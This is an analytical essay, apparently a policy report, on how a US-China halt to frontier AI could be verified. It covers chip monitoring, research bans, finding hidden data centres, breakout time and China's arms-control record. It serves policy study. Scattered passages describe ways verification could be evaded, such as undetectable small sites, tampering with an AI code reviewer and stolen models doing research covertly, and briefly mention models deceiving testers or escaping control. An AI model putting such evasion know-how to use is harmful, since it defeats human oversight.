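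Features built into the chips would give the clearest view of what they were computing, because each chip would sign a certificate for every job, confirming which model it ran and on what data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used an existing version in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. But researchers have a long record of breaking such features. Intel counted 55 weaknesses in 2024 across its own and a competitor's. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies.

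A flaw in the hardware often can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is one reason to prefer taps and sensors that technicians can attach to existing chips. But accurate monitoring might take one sensor for every chip, or millions in all. One per server rack would be cheaper but would leave more computing unexplained. Taps are useless if the traffic is encrypted and the operator won't share the key.

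The layers that depend on people would help protect the technical ones, because large-scale tampering with chips or sensors would take many accomplices. These human layers may become less useful as AI takes over more of the work and a secret project needs fewer staff.

### Access now or technology later

Some checks could begin quickly, but most of those that work now require foreign inspectors on site. The methods that would protect secrets best are years away. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so an earlier stop would require the two countries to show each other more. That is a particular problem for Beijing if Chen Yixin's ministry is determined to keep foreigners away from Chinese data.

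Governments could avoid some inspections by turning chips off. The draft requires this wherever inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, and checking that a machine has no power is fairly easy. But turning chips off would deprive companies and hospitals of AI they were allowed to use.

Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest to open to inspection. The draft allows more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors there, but acknowledges that countries might consider unequal treatment unfair. Countries would also need to be able to trust the automatic checks, and the technology for them is still immature.

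Governments could shorten the wait without first agreeing to stop anything. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no work. They knew of $4.1 million in grants for secure processors and similar devices in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million after that. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security features inside chips since a report more than a year earlier. They still expected robust versions to take two to five years.

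## Checking research and finding secret projects

A complete register of chips would not stop AI from advancing, because researchers would keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Much of that work needs little equipment. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Aaron Scher, who led the work on the draft treaty, examines how governments might police it. He cites Peter Barnett, who analyzed the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of them. The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without registering them.

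Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and the benefit of some of the most important innovations depends on scale. A secret team running small experiments would need more chips to find out which of its ideas mattered, and using those chips would make the team easier to detect.

For now, a secret project would need researchers with rare skills as well as chips. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier, few enough for governments to track. But AI is taking over more of their work, and anyone who has an AI system can copy it. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Once AI systems can do the research alone, however, a secret project will need only chips.

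China may already have more smuggled chips than Scher and colleagues estimated. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these chips. If Beijing left some of them out of its declaration, Washington would have no reliable sales records to check it against.

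### Restricting research

Scher would ban research likely to make frontier AI more capable, and possibly research into better AI chips. The ban would also cover work that could undermine the checks, such as methods for training one model across many scattered sites. Related research would stay legal but monitored. OpenAI and DeepSeek could keep running their existing models under close supervision.

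The paper does not settle exactly where the ban would begin. A technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general-purpose one. Inspectors can't judge such cases until the two governments write a rule for them.

Scher lists 28 measures, five of which help with compliance or prevention more than they check for violations. Scher ranks them by an informal judgment of their benefits and drawbacks, and does not estimate how often each would catch a violation. The table lists ten of the checks.

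| Check | How it would work | Scher's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Staff report secret projects through protected channels, with rewards and asylum for their families | Among the best ways to find secret projects; easy to start |
| Intelligence gathering | Agencies watch likely organisations and search for unknown ones | Also among the best, but AI research leaves fewer physical traces than weapons programmes |
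| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers and officials | Easy to start |
| Polygraphs | Examiners screen researchers and officials for lies | Reliability unproven; a weak signal might still prompt an investigation |
| AI review of code | An AI reads a company's code and reports only possible violations | Among the best checks on declared companies, if inspectors can trust the AI and know it saw everything |
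| Resident auditors | Inspectors work full-time inside companies | Second among checks on declared companies; American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 |
| Signed statements | Five or more employees from different divisions certify compliance | Cheap, but useless against a highly competent violator |
| Testing models | Outsiders look for improvements that permitted work can't explain | Can justify an investigation but can't prove a violation |
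| Review of training runs | Inspectors check large runs for new methods | Especially valuable, but blind to secret data centres |
| Monitoring AI use | Software scans questions and answers for forbidden research | Among the best on declared chips; high confidence requires covering nearly all chips |

Reviewing training runs could be useful even if inspectors missed the research itself. A secret team might discover a better method on a few chips but would want a large data centre to exploit it. If inspectors checked the code at every large site, the team could use its discovery only on chips it had hidden.

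Whistleblowing would probably be harder to rely on in China. Scher takes as a model an American financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would risk far more than a job, so the offer of asylum might matter more than the money. Baker and colleagues say the value of such programmes depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

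Scher also suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country had accepted in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows whether a great power would allow it. Unlike the convention, the draft AI treaty would let Washington and Beijing veto inspections of their own territory.

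Making frontier research a crime would reduce it even without inspections, because investors would withdraw and most scientists would move to other work. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also depends on credible enforcement, and a government running a secret project would be unlikely to prosecute its own researchers. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban on research, and considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem.

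### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission. Cooling equipment is the most useful thing they show, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 has no distinctive features outside. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

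That threshold comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they thought the upper end would be hard to conceal.

Electricity records can reveal a data centre's large, steady load, but smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar patterns. By a 2023 estimate that was probably too low, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so investigators would have many candidates even if they checked only those. They would also need the electricity company's help. China's main grid companies belong to the state, so Washington could not treat their records as independent evidence.

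Investigators can also start from supply chains, because they can follow a chip without knowing where it ended up. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would set a rough but very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

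Trade records are more useful for finding smuggling routes than for measuring how many chips pass along them. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth about $13.4 million, or fewer than 500 chips at $30,000 each. If Epoch AI is right, that is a tiny fraction of the total.

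Human sources and intercepted communications can reveal what a building is for, which a photograph often can't. Agencies could look for unusual hiring, payments or chip rentals, and for researchers who stop publishing. Projects that involve more people are easier to find. A small team that communicates little may leave nothing to intercept, and an informant may be mistaken or lying. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing without the other side's cooperation.

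Unusual locations are probably less of a worry than they sound. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered undersea sites a comparatively unlikely way to cheat. Building one would be easier to notice than running it, and large training runs need frequent repairs. Unexpected faults interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips about once every three hours.

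### How large a secret project might be

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan imagines a US-China deal in 2029. The group estimates that if Beijing began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives the group's median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later discovers the hidden chips. The group's members disagreed about the modelling and say they remain very uncertain.

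In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox give two reasons for optimism. About 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare, and a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

The second reason is much weaker for a verified stop. Plan A lets computing power grow and open development continue for years before a full pause, so a secret project would have to catch up with open projects that were still advancing, and do so with far fewer chips. Under a stop, the open projects would not advance, so a share of the world's computing power that looks negligible under Plan A could be decisive. At the rates used for the draft treaty, 1.5 million H100s could repeat the training of Grok 4 in four to ten days.

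### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks or leaves an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes setting the limits of an AI pause in the same way. Negotiators would first decide how much warning they needed, then restrict chips and models until no one could reach dangerous AI in less time than that.

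The calculation is harder for AI than for uranium because a more capable model speeds up work on its successor, whereas enriching half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up enriching the rest. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous system may therefore take less time than the fifth before it, and a model that is safe in itself may leave too little warning before a dangerous one is built.

Four things mainly determine how much time there would be:

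- **Chips.** More chips allow faster experiments and larger training runs. Keeping the strongest models might be acceptable if each country gave up many of its chips.
- **Stored models.** A violator that starts from a frontier model has less left to do, and can use the model as a researcher.
- **Known methods.** Every improvement in algorithms, whether leaked or discovered in secret, makes the remaining chips go further.
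- **Trained staff.** An experienced team can restart quickly, whereas a government that has dispersed its researchers must first bring them back.

The post recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years, partly because any estimate could be badly wrong. If negotiators aimed for three years and the true figure was one year, they would still have time to react, but they might not if they aimed for one year and the true figure was four months.

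The post also estimates that full recursive self-improvement is only one or two years away at the current pace. If so, freezing today's models and leaving all the chips in place would not give enough warning. The post therefore suggests, on what it calls a gut instinct, destroying the parameters of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

It would be hard to verify that a company had destroyed a model, because a model is a set of files and nobody can prove that no copy remains. Scher doubts that companies' security would withstand a well-resourced state, so spies may already have copies. Open-weight models also limit how far deletion can set anyone back.

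The catch-up time in Gan's model is a narrower measure, but it shows why a fixed deadline for detecting violations would not be enough. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating by the trailing country would be in time at the start of a pause but too late a year later, because growing computing power would have cut the catch-up time to 8.6 months.

In Gan's example, inspectors using the minimum monitoring needed to deter the trailing country would take 31 months on average to find a violation. The most monitoring that both countries would willingly pay for would give inspectors about a 49 percent chance of finding one within 12 months. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about four and a half times as much monitoring. At those illustrative costs, a government that wants near-certain detection may have to pay more than the agreement is worth to it.

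### The political cost of inspection

Governments often have good reason to protect the information that would reassure their rivals. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, treat this trade-off between transparency and security as a basic difficulty. They also point to the uneven burden of proof. A government can't prove that it has no secret data centre, so a suspicious rival can always ask for another inspection.

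Even an exchange limited to safety information could reveal too much. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist, in *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), that data used to monitor safety is hard to distinguish from information important to development. A detailed report on why a model deceived its testers, for example, might describe how its developer had trained it. The results of a hacking test show a rival what the model can do and where it is weak.

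For a verified stop, each country has to learn something about the other's test results, even if only that a training run complied. If the two countries adopted the same tests but kept the results to themselves, that might help each regulate its own companies, but neither would know whether the other had stopped.

Chinese officials would have several reasons to resist. Some fear that a request for safety data is a ruse to obtain China's technical secrets. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have also made officials wary of any deal that might fix the country in second place. Foreign inspectors who could enter Chinese laboratories and question their staff would obviously remind them of those treaties. The Ministry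 of State Security's concern for secrecy would be another obstacle.

American companies would have more to lose commercially, because their methods are more advanced. Scher notes that the most valuable algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. If a Chinese inspector learned one, it could help China in a later race. Automated review would reduce this danger, because inspectors would see its findings instead of the code. But both sides would have to trust the reviewing AI, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

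A ban on research would also give both governments new powers over their own citizens. Scher warns that officials could use the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. China already watches its researchers closely, so the change might be greater in the United States, where companies would have to show their research plans to inspectors, and scientists could go to prison for forbidden work. American law already treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and the government can block publication of some patent applications. Extending such rules to a large commercial industry would still set off a major political fight.

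### Which violations could be caught

Inspectors with continuous access and the power to have unexplained chips turned off could reliably catch a large forbidden training run at a declared data centre. They could probably also prevent large numbers of new chips from disappearing, because so few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider both problems solvable with known methods if governments grant the necessary access. Their analysis leaves out the political and legal obstacles.

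For hidden sites, the table applies the rates used for the draft treaty to clusters of different sizes and compares the results with the chance of finding each cluster.

| Hidden H100s | Time to break the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's training | Prospects of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 to 10 months | 160 to 400 years | Poor without an informant |
| 1,000 | 12 to 29 days | 16 to 40 years | Uncertain, and poor if concealed |
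| 10,000 | 1 to 3 days | 1.6 to 4 years | Good if not concealed, otherwise uncertain |
| 100,000 | 3 to 7 hours | 2 to 5 months | Good, but concealment can't be ruled out |

A small secret site could therefore easily violate the draft without coming near the current frontier. The sites most likely to escape notice are also the least able to train a powerful new model from scratch. A moderate chance of discovery might be enough to deter larger sites. In the worked example, a chance of 13 to 38 percent was enough to deter cheating.

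That reassurance depends on the limits on research. If algorithms kept improving at their usual pace for three years, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could produce a model as capable as Grok 4 in three to eight weeks instead of 1.6 to 4 years. Inspectors are unlikely to catch every small team working on better algorithms. They would have to rely on the ban to slow progress and on informants to expose larger efforts.

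The hardest violation to detect would be a hidden site that uses an existing model to do AI research. It would need very few people and fewer chips than a large training run, and the model could be stolen or downloaded. What the site could achieve depends on how well existing AI can do research without human help and with little computing power for experiments. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would slow it down.

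## China's record in arms control and the fear of cheating

Inspectors would miss some violations of an AI agreement, so its success would depend heavily on how likely each government is to cheat. American sceptics expect China to cheat. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute a week before a Trump-Xi summit, advised Washington to talk to China about AI but not to sign anything. It based this advice on two failed treaties.

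### The naval treaty and the ban on biological weapons

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. R Street concedes that the treaty appeared to work for about a decade. Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed in a different way. The Soviet Union signed it, immediately began a secret weapons programme and built one of the largest in history. South Africa and Iraq also cheated, and the countries that complied did not anticipate the cheating.

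R Street blames both failures on difficult verification and how little countries lost by defecting. That explanation is right for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, but it doesn't fit the naval treaty. Battleships are hard to hide and take years to build, and Japan left openly, giving the two years' notice that the treaty required. It objected mainly to the terms, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States.

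The naval treaty therefore mostly shows the risk of asking a rising power to accept second place. China might resent a freeze on today's models as Japan resented the naval limits, and leave once it felt strong enough. The treaty also shows the risk of withdrawal. Japan's rivals had two years to prepare for the end of the limits, but a country that left an AI agreement with its chips and models intact might need only months to reach a forbidden capability.

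R Street also argues that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its abilities. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits the computing used in training, which inspectors can measure. R Street is more convincing when it says that permitted research looks just like forbidden research. A large training run resembles a battleship because it needs expensive equipment that few companies make, but a small team working on algorithms, or a hidden site running a stolen model, is more like a biological laboratory. An AI agreement would share the convention's weakness wherever it depended on restricting research.

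Inspectors would still make some difference. Baker and colleagues point out that governments can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate with checks, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors for the Soviet Union to refuse.

R Street would settle for continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and a crisis channel like the Cold War hotline. The United States would lose little if China ignored these measures, but they wouldn't stop a race. R Street doesn't mention China's treaty record, and China isn't among the governments it accuses of defecting.

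### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

China stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than 20 years before joining in March 1992, but it had begun to accept some inspection by then. In 1984 it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A year later it became the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to offer to open some civilian plants to inspection. The offer surprised other delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times article *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that in 2002 the country became the first of the five to complete the procedures for an Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement.

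These commitments demanded less than they appear to. The treaty lets the five powers keep their weapons, and the IAEA applies its checks only at selected facilities in those countries. In its statement for 2020, the agency found no sign that any of the five had secretly withdrawn material from those checks, but this finding does not cover material outside them. The American, British and French protocols also let inspectors make extra visits, called complementary access, but China's does not. Hiroshima for Peace describes the checks in China and Russia as more limited.

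China has a mixed record on preventing the spread of nuclear technology. After China joined the treaty, one of its state companies sold Pakistan's nuclear weapons laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for uranium centrifuges. When the sale became public in 1996, Beijing promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors. More recently the trouble has been with missile technology, which the treaty does not cover. In 2021 Washington sanctioned three entities in China for supplying Iran, North Korea and Syria with goods that could help them build missiles, as Rosa Hernández and Quinn reported in *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (2022).

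### The Chemical Weapons Convention

China has accepted far more inspection of its chemical industry. It was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and bans the weapons outright. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper from the State Council Information Office, says China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and that no other member has received as many. The industrial inspections average about 18 a year, at sites with trade secrets to protect, so Beijing has no blanket objection to foreign inspectors.

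However, the number of inspections measures access, not compliance. China receives so many partly because it has declared more industrial sites than any other country. Inspectors also visit only declared sites.

In 2021 the State Department accused Russia, China and Iran of not fully complying with treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, as Bugos and Masterson reported in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (2021). In 2022 it named Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria, but not China, as having failed to uphold the convention. Given the earlier accusation, China's absence from the 2022 list doesn't prove that Washington was satisfied with its compliance.

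The convention also requires Japan to pay to destroy the large quantities of chemical weapons its troops left in China after the Second World War, which Beijing says have since poisoned more than 2,000 people. The rules are the same for every member, and China gave up no weapon that it considered essential. A stop to frontier AI development would not include a clean-up paid for by another country, and it would require a harder sacrifice from China.

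### The moratorium on nuclear tests

China has not openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1996, when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That halt is the closest it has come to accepting a freeze while behind. It had carried out 45 tests, while the United States had carried out 1,054 and learned more about designing warheads. Neither country has ratified the treaty, which has never come into force.

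On 6 February 2026 the United States for the first time directly accused China of breaking its commitment. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing other tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. China's Foreign Ministry called the charge groundless.

The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. A station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from around Lop Nur, China's test site, some 450 miles away. Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR found the wave pattern consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute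 the accusation.

The treaty's monitoring organisation detected two tiny events 12 seconds apart. Its network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one group of tunnels taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but the site is large and China could have tested elsewhere.

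DiNanno said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an American scientific review which found that a cavity in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-ton test would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. A salt cavity can make an explosion look up to 70 times smaller. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur's geology suits the method because the site is in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's known tests there took place in granite and other rock.

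Even if a small nuclear reaction took place, Beijing might not regard it as a violation. Liang writes that the negotiators all understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. But the text doesn't define "explosion", and Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, told NPR in *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that China and Russia may think it permits very small ones. Still, a government that believed its tests were legal would have had less reason to hide them.

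Both governments have given reason to suspect their motives. In its 2020 compliance report, the State Department said China had frequently blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. China's white paper mentions only the six stations that have gained certification since December 2016. But the State Department did not mention the alleged test in its April 2025 report, almost five years after the event. It made the accusation public only after Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, and Beijing called the accusation a pretext for resuming tests.

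Rodgers and Bermudez suggest a more innocent reason for the delay. American scientists ran experiments between 2021 and 2023 to learn what a concealed test looks like, which may have helped analysts reinterpret the 2020 data. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported another such experiment in October.

China has kept the moratorium on large tests for 30 years, but nobody outside the two governments can be sure about small ones. On-site inspections might have settled the question, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force, which requires both countries to ratify it. An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems. A ceiling in FLOP is easier to define than an explosion, inspectors could start work on the first day, and the two governments could agree in advance that cutting off a monitor is itself a violation.

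### Refusing to negotiate over nuclear weapons

China has consistently refused to limit the size of its nuclear arsenal. Trump has sought three-way talks with Russia and China since his first term, and Beijing has rejected them since 2019. In February 2026, as Newsday reported, China's envoy in Geneva called the demand "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible". The Foreign Ministry refused again in October.

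China's main reason for staying out of nuclear disarmament talks is that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to estimates from a Stockholm research institute cited in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. Beijing says the two larger powers have a "special and primary responsibility" to disarm first and that it will join when conditions are ripe. Meanwhile, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's nuclear modernisation has accelerated and expanded, with more warheads in production.

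A limit on numbers would not necessarily have constrained China. New START, the last American-Russian arms treaty, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Lewis thinks China would be unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. But New START also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspection is more dangerous for a country with few weapons, because an enemy that learned where they were might hope to destroy them all.

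This history counts against the result of the worked example, in which the weaker side welcomes a stop. China is the weaker side in nuclear weapons, and it has preferred to keep building. One explanation is that second place in a nuclear race is tolerable, since a few hundred warheads that can survive an attack are enough to deter one. China could also expect to narrow the gap. TRT World's *Beijing rejects Trump’s call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia* reported that Trump predicted in 2025 that China would catch up within five years. If Chinese leaders think about AI in the same way, they will refuse limits until they are nearly equal. They would have reason to act differently only if they believed that losing the AI race would be permanent, or that AI might escape everyone's control.

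China has also broken off arms control talks because of other disputes. American and Chinese officials held consultations in November 2023. In July 2024 Beijing announced that it was postponing the next round because of American arms sales to Taiwan, as Liang reported in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024). Since the first meeting, Washington had approved four arms packages for Taiwan, worth $300 million, $75 million, $300 million and $360 million. The State Department said that tying the two issues made an arms race more likely.

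China broke no agreement by suspending the talks, and the first round had reportedly achieved little. That November, Xi still agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025). The suspension is nonetheless a bad sign for an arrangement that would need inspectors at work every day. The US regularly approves arms for Taiwan, and Beijing might be tempted to shut inspectors out each time.

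China has since become slightly more open to nuclear talks. By September 2026 the Trump administration had been quietly discussing China's arsenal and the suspected tests with Beijing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 19 November Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi also called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, a position that La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) traces to a 1999 speech by former president Jiang Zemin. Beijing has long held that aim while refusing to discuss numbers, so its general statements in favour of controlling AI deserve similar caution.

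### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

The clearest proven violation on Chinese territory involved CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas once common in insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, China and other developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010, and China reported that it had done so early.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American government's atmospheric research agency and colleagues found that global emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, which suggested that someone was making the gas again. A year later a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Some Chinese foam manufacturers had meanwhile admitted to environmental investigators that they used CFC-11 because it was cheap.

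Beijing disputed the scale of the problem but raided factories and tightened its checks. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to roughly their level before the rise.

No public evidence suggests that China's leaders ordered the production. Companies broke the rules for profit and local officials failed to stop them, which could also happen under an AI agreement that Beijing sincerely wanted to keep. The violation came to light because the gas drifted over foreign instruments, and exposing it still took about six years. A hidden data centre emits nothing so distinctive. Beijing acted quickly once foreigners had evidence that was hard to deny, but it had little strategic reason to protect foam manufacturers. It might be slower to shut down a laboratory close to a breakthrough.

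### What China has been willing to accept

China has generally joined arms control treaties that did not restrict its most important programmes. It entered the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear power, and it has accepted the most inspection in civilian chemistry and the least around its nuclear weapons. It has never accepted an inspected limit on a military capability it was still building up, and many Chinese officials would see a verified stop as such a limit. Frontier AI falls somewhere between civilian chemistry and nuclear weapons, because private companies develop it but the state counts on it for military and economic strength.

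The test ban is the main exception, because it stopped China from catching up in an area where it was far behind. But it applied to all five nuclear powers at once, and the early monitoring was mostly from a distance. China also later expanded its arsenal without openly testing, so the ban held China back less than you would expect from the gap in tests.

Beijing also prefers agreements negotiated among many countries to bilateral ones with Washington. In the white paper, it supports a verified ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, but insists on negotiating it in the Conference on Disarmament, a body of some 65 countries that acts only by consensus. It also wants to add compulsory verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected a draft protocol for this in 2001, so China can support the idea with little risk of being inspected. Mokry (2026), in *China's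 Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, reads the white paper as a sign that China wants to shape the rules more than to take part in reducing arms.

This attitude may change as China grows stronger. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* presents one scholar's argument that the larger arsenal will force Beijing to take nuclear risk reduction seriously. The equivalent in AI would be China becoming willing to negotiate once its models had almost caught up. Washington would then have the most reason to hurry and the least to offer.

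The record doesn't support the claim that China signs agreements intending to break them. None of these cases has been shown to be comparable to the secret Soviet weapons programme. But the record is weak evidence of how China would behave under a stop, because China might gain much more from cheating on one than it could from a small nuclear test.

### American withdrawals

Beijing has to make the same judgment about Washington, whose recent record consists largely of leaving agreements openly:

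- In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted defences against nuclear missiles.
- In 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran, to which China was also a party.
- In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia, after accusing Moscow of violating it.
- In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another.

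The treaties permitted withdrawal, and the United States had a serious complaint about Russia's conduct under their missile treaty. Beijing may care more about the consequences. In the white paper, the Chinese government complains that "a certain country" left the two missile treaties, expanded its missile defences and placed intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific. R Street has a similar fear about China, that it would leave a treaty and then build whatever it wants.

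The Iran deal is probably the most worrying precedent for a weaker party. In 2015 Iran agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and to let inspectors check. Less than three years later Trump withdrew from the deal and restored sanctions. Iran began to suspend its own obligations in May 2019. By July 2024 the American secretary of state put its breakout time at one or two weeks, while the deal had aimed for a year or more. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, according to Hiroshima Prefecture (2026).

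An American official would reply that Iran had by then accumulated about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far beyond what the deal allowed. China also has nuclear weapons, so other countries would probably be more reluctant to bomb its data centres. But a Chinese official could still conclude that a country can give up its progress, let inspectors record where everything is, and then lose what it was promised in return when Americans elect a new president.

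Senate approval would not remove that risk, because presidents have also withdrawn from ratified treaties. Beijing might therefore worry more about an open American exit than about secret American cheating. American companies have more chips and better models, so they could restart sooner and pull ahead. Destroying or disabling chips on both sides would slow a restart, and so would a long notice period if inspectors stayed until it ended. China would have as much reason as the United States to insist on these terms.

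## The US-China talks from 2023 to December 2026 and what blocks a deal

Negotiators have not reached questions like these. Since 2023 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, to hold a dialogue about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither has publicly asked the other to stop or slow any AI development.

### Woodside, Geneva and Peru

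The first high-level talks on the dangers of AI took place in 2023 in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency line for AI, like the red telephone of the Cold War, and they authorised further talks.

Those talks began in Geneva in 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The delegates soon turned to export controls on chips, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back.

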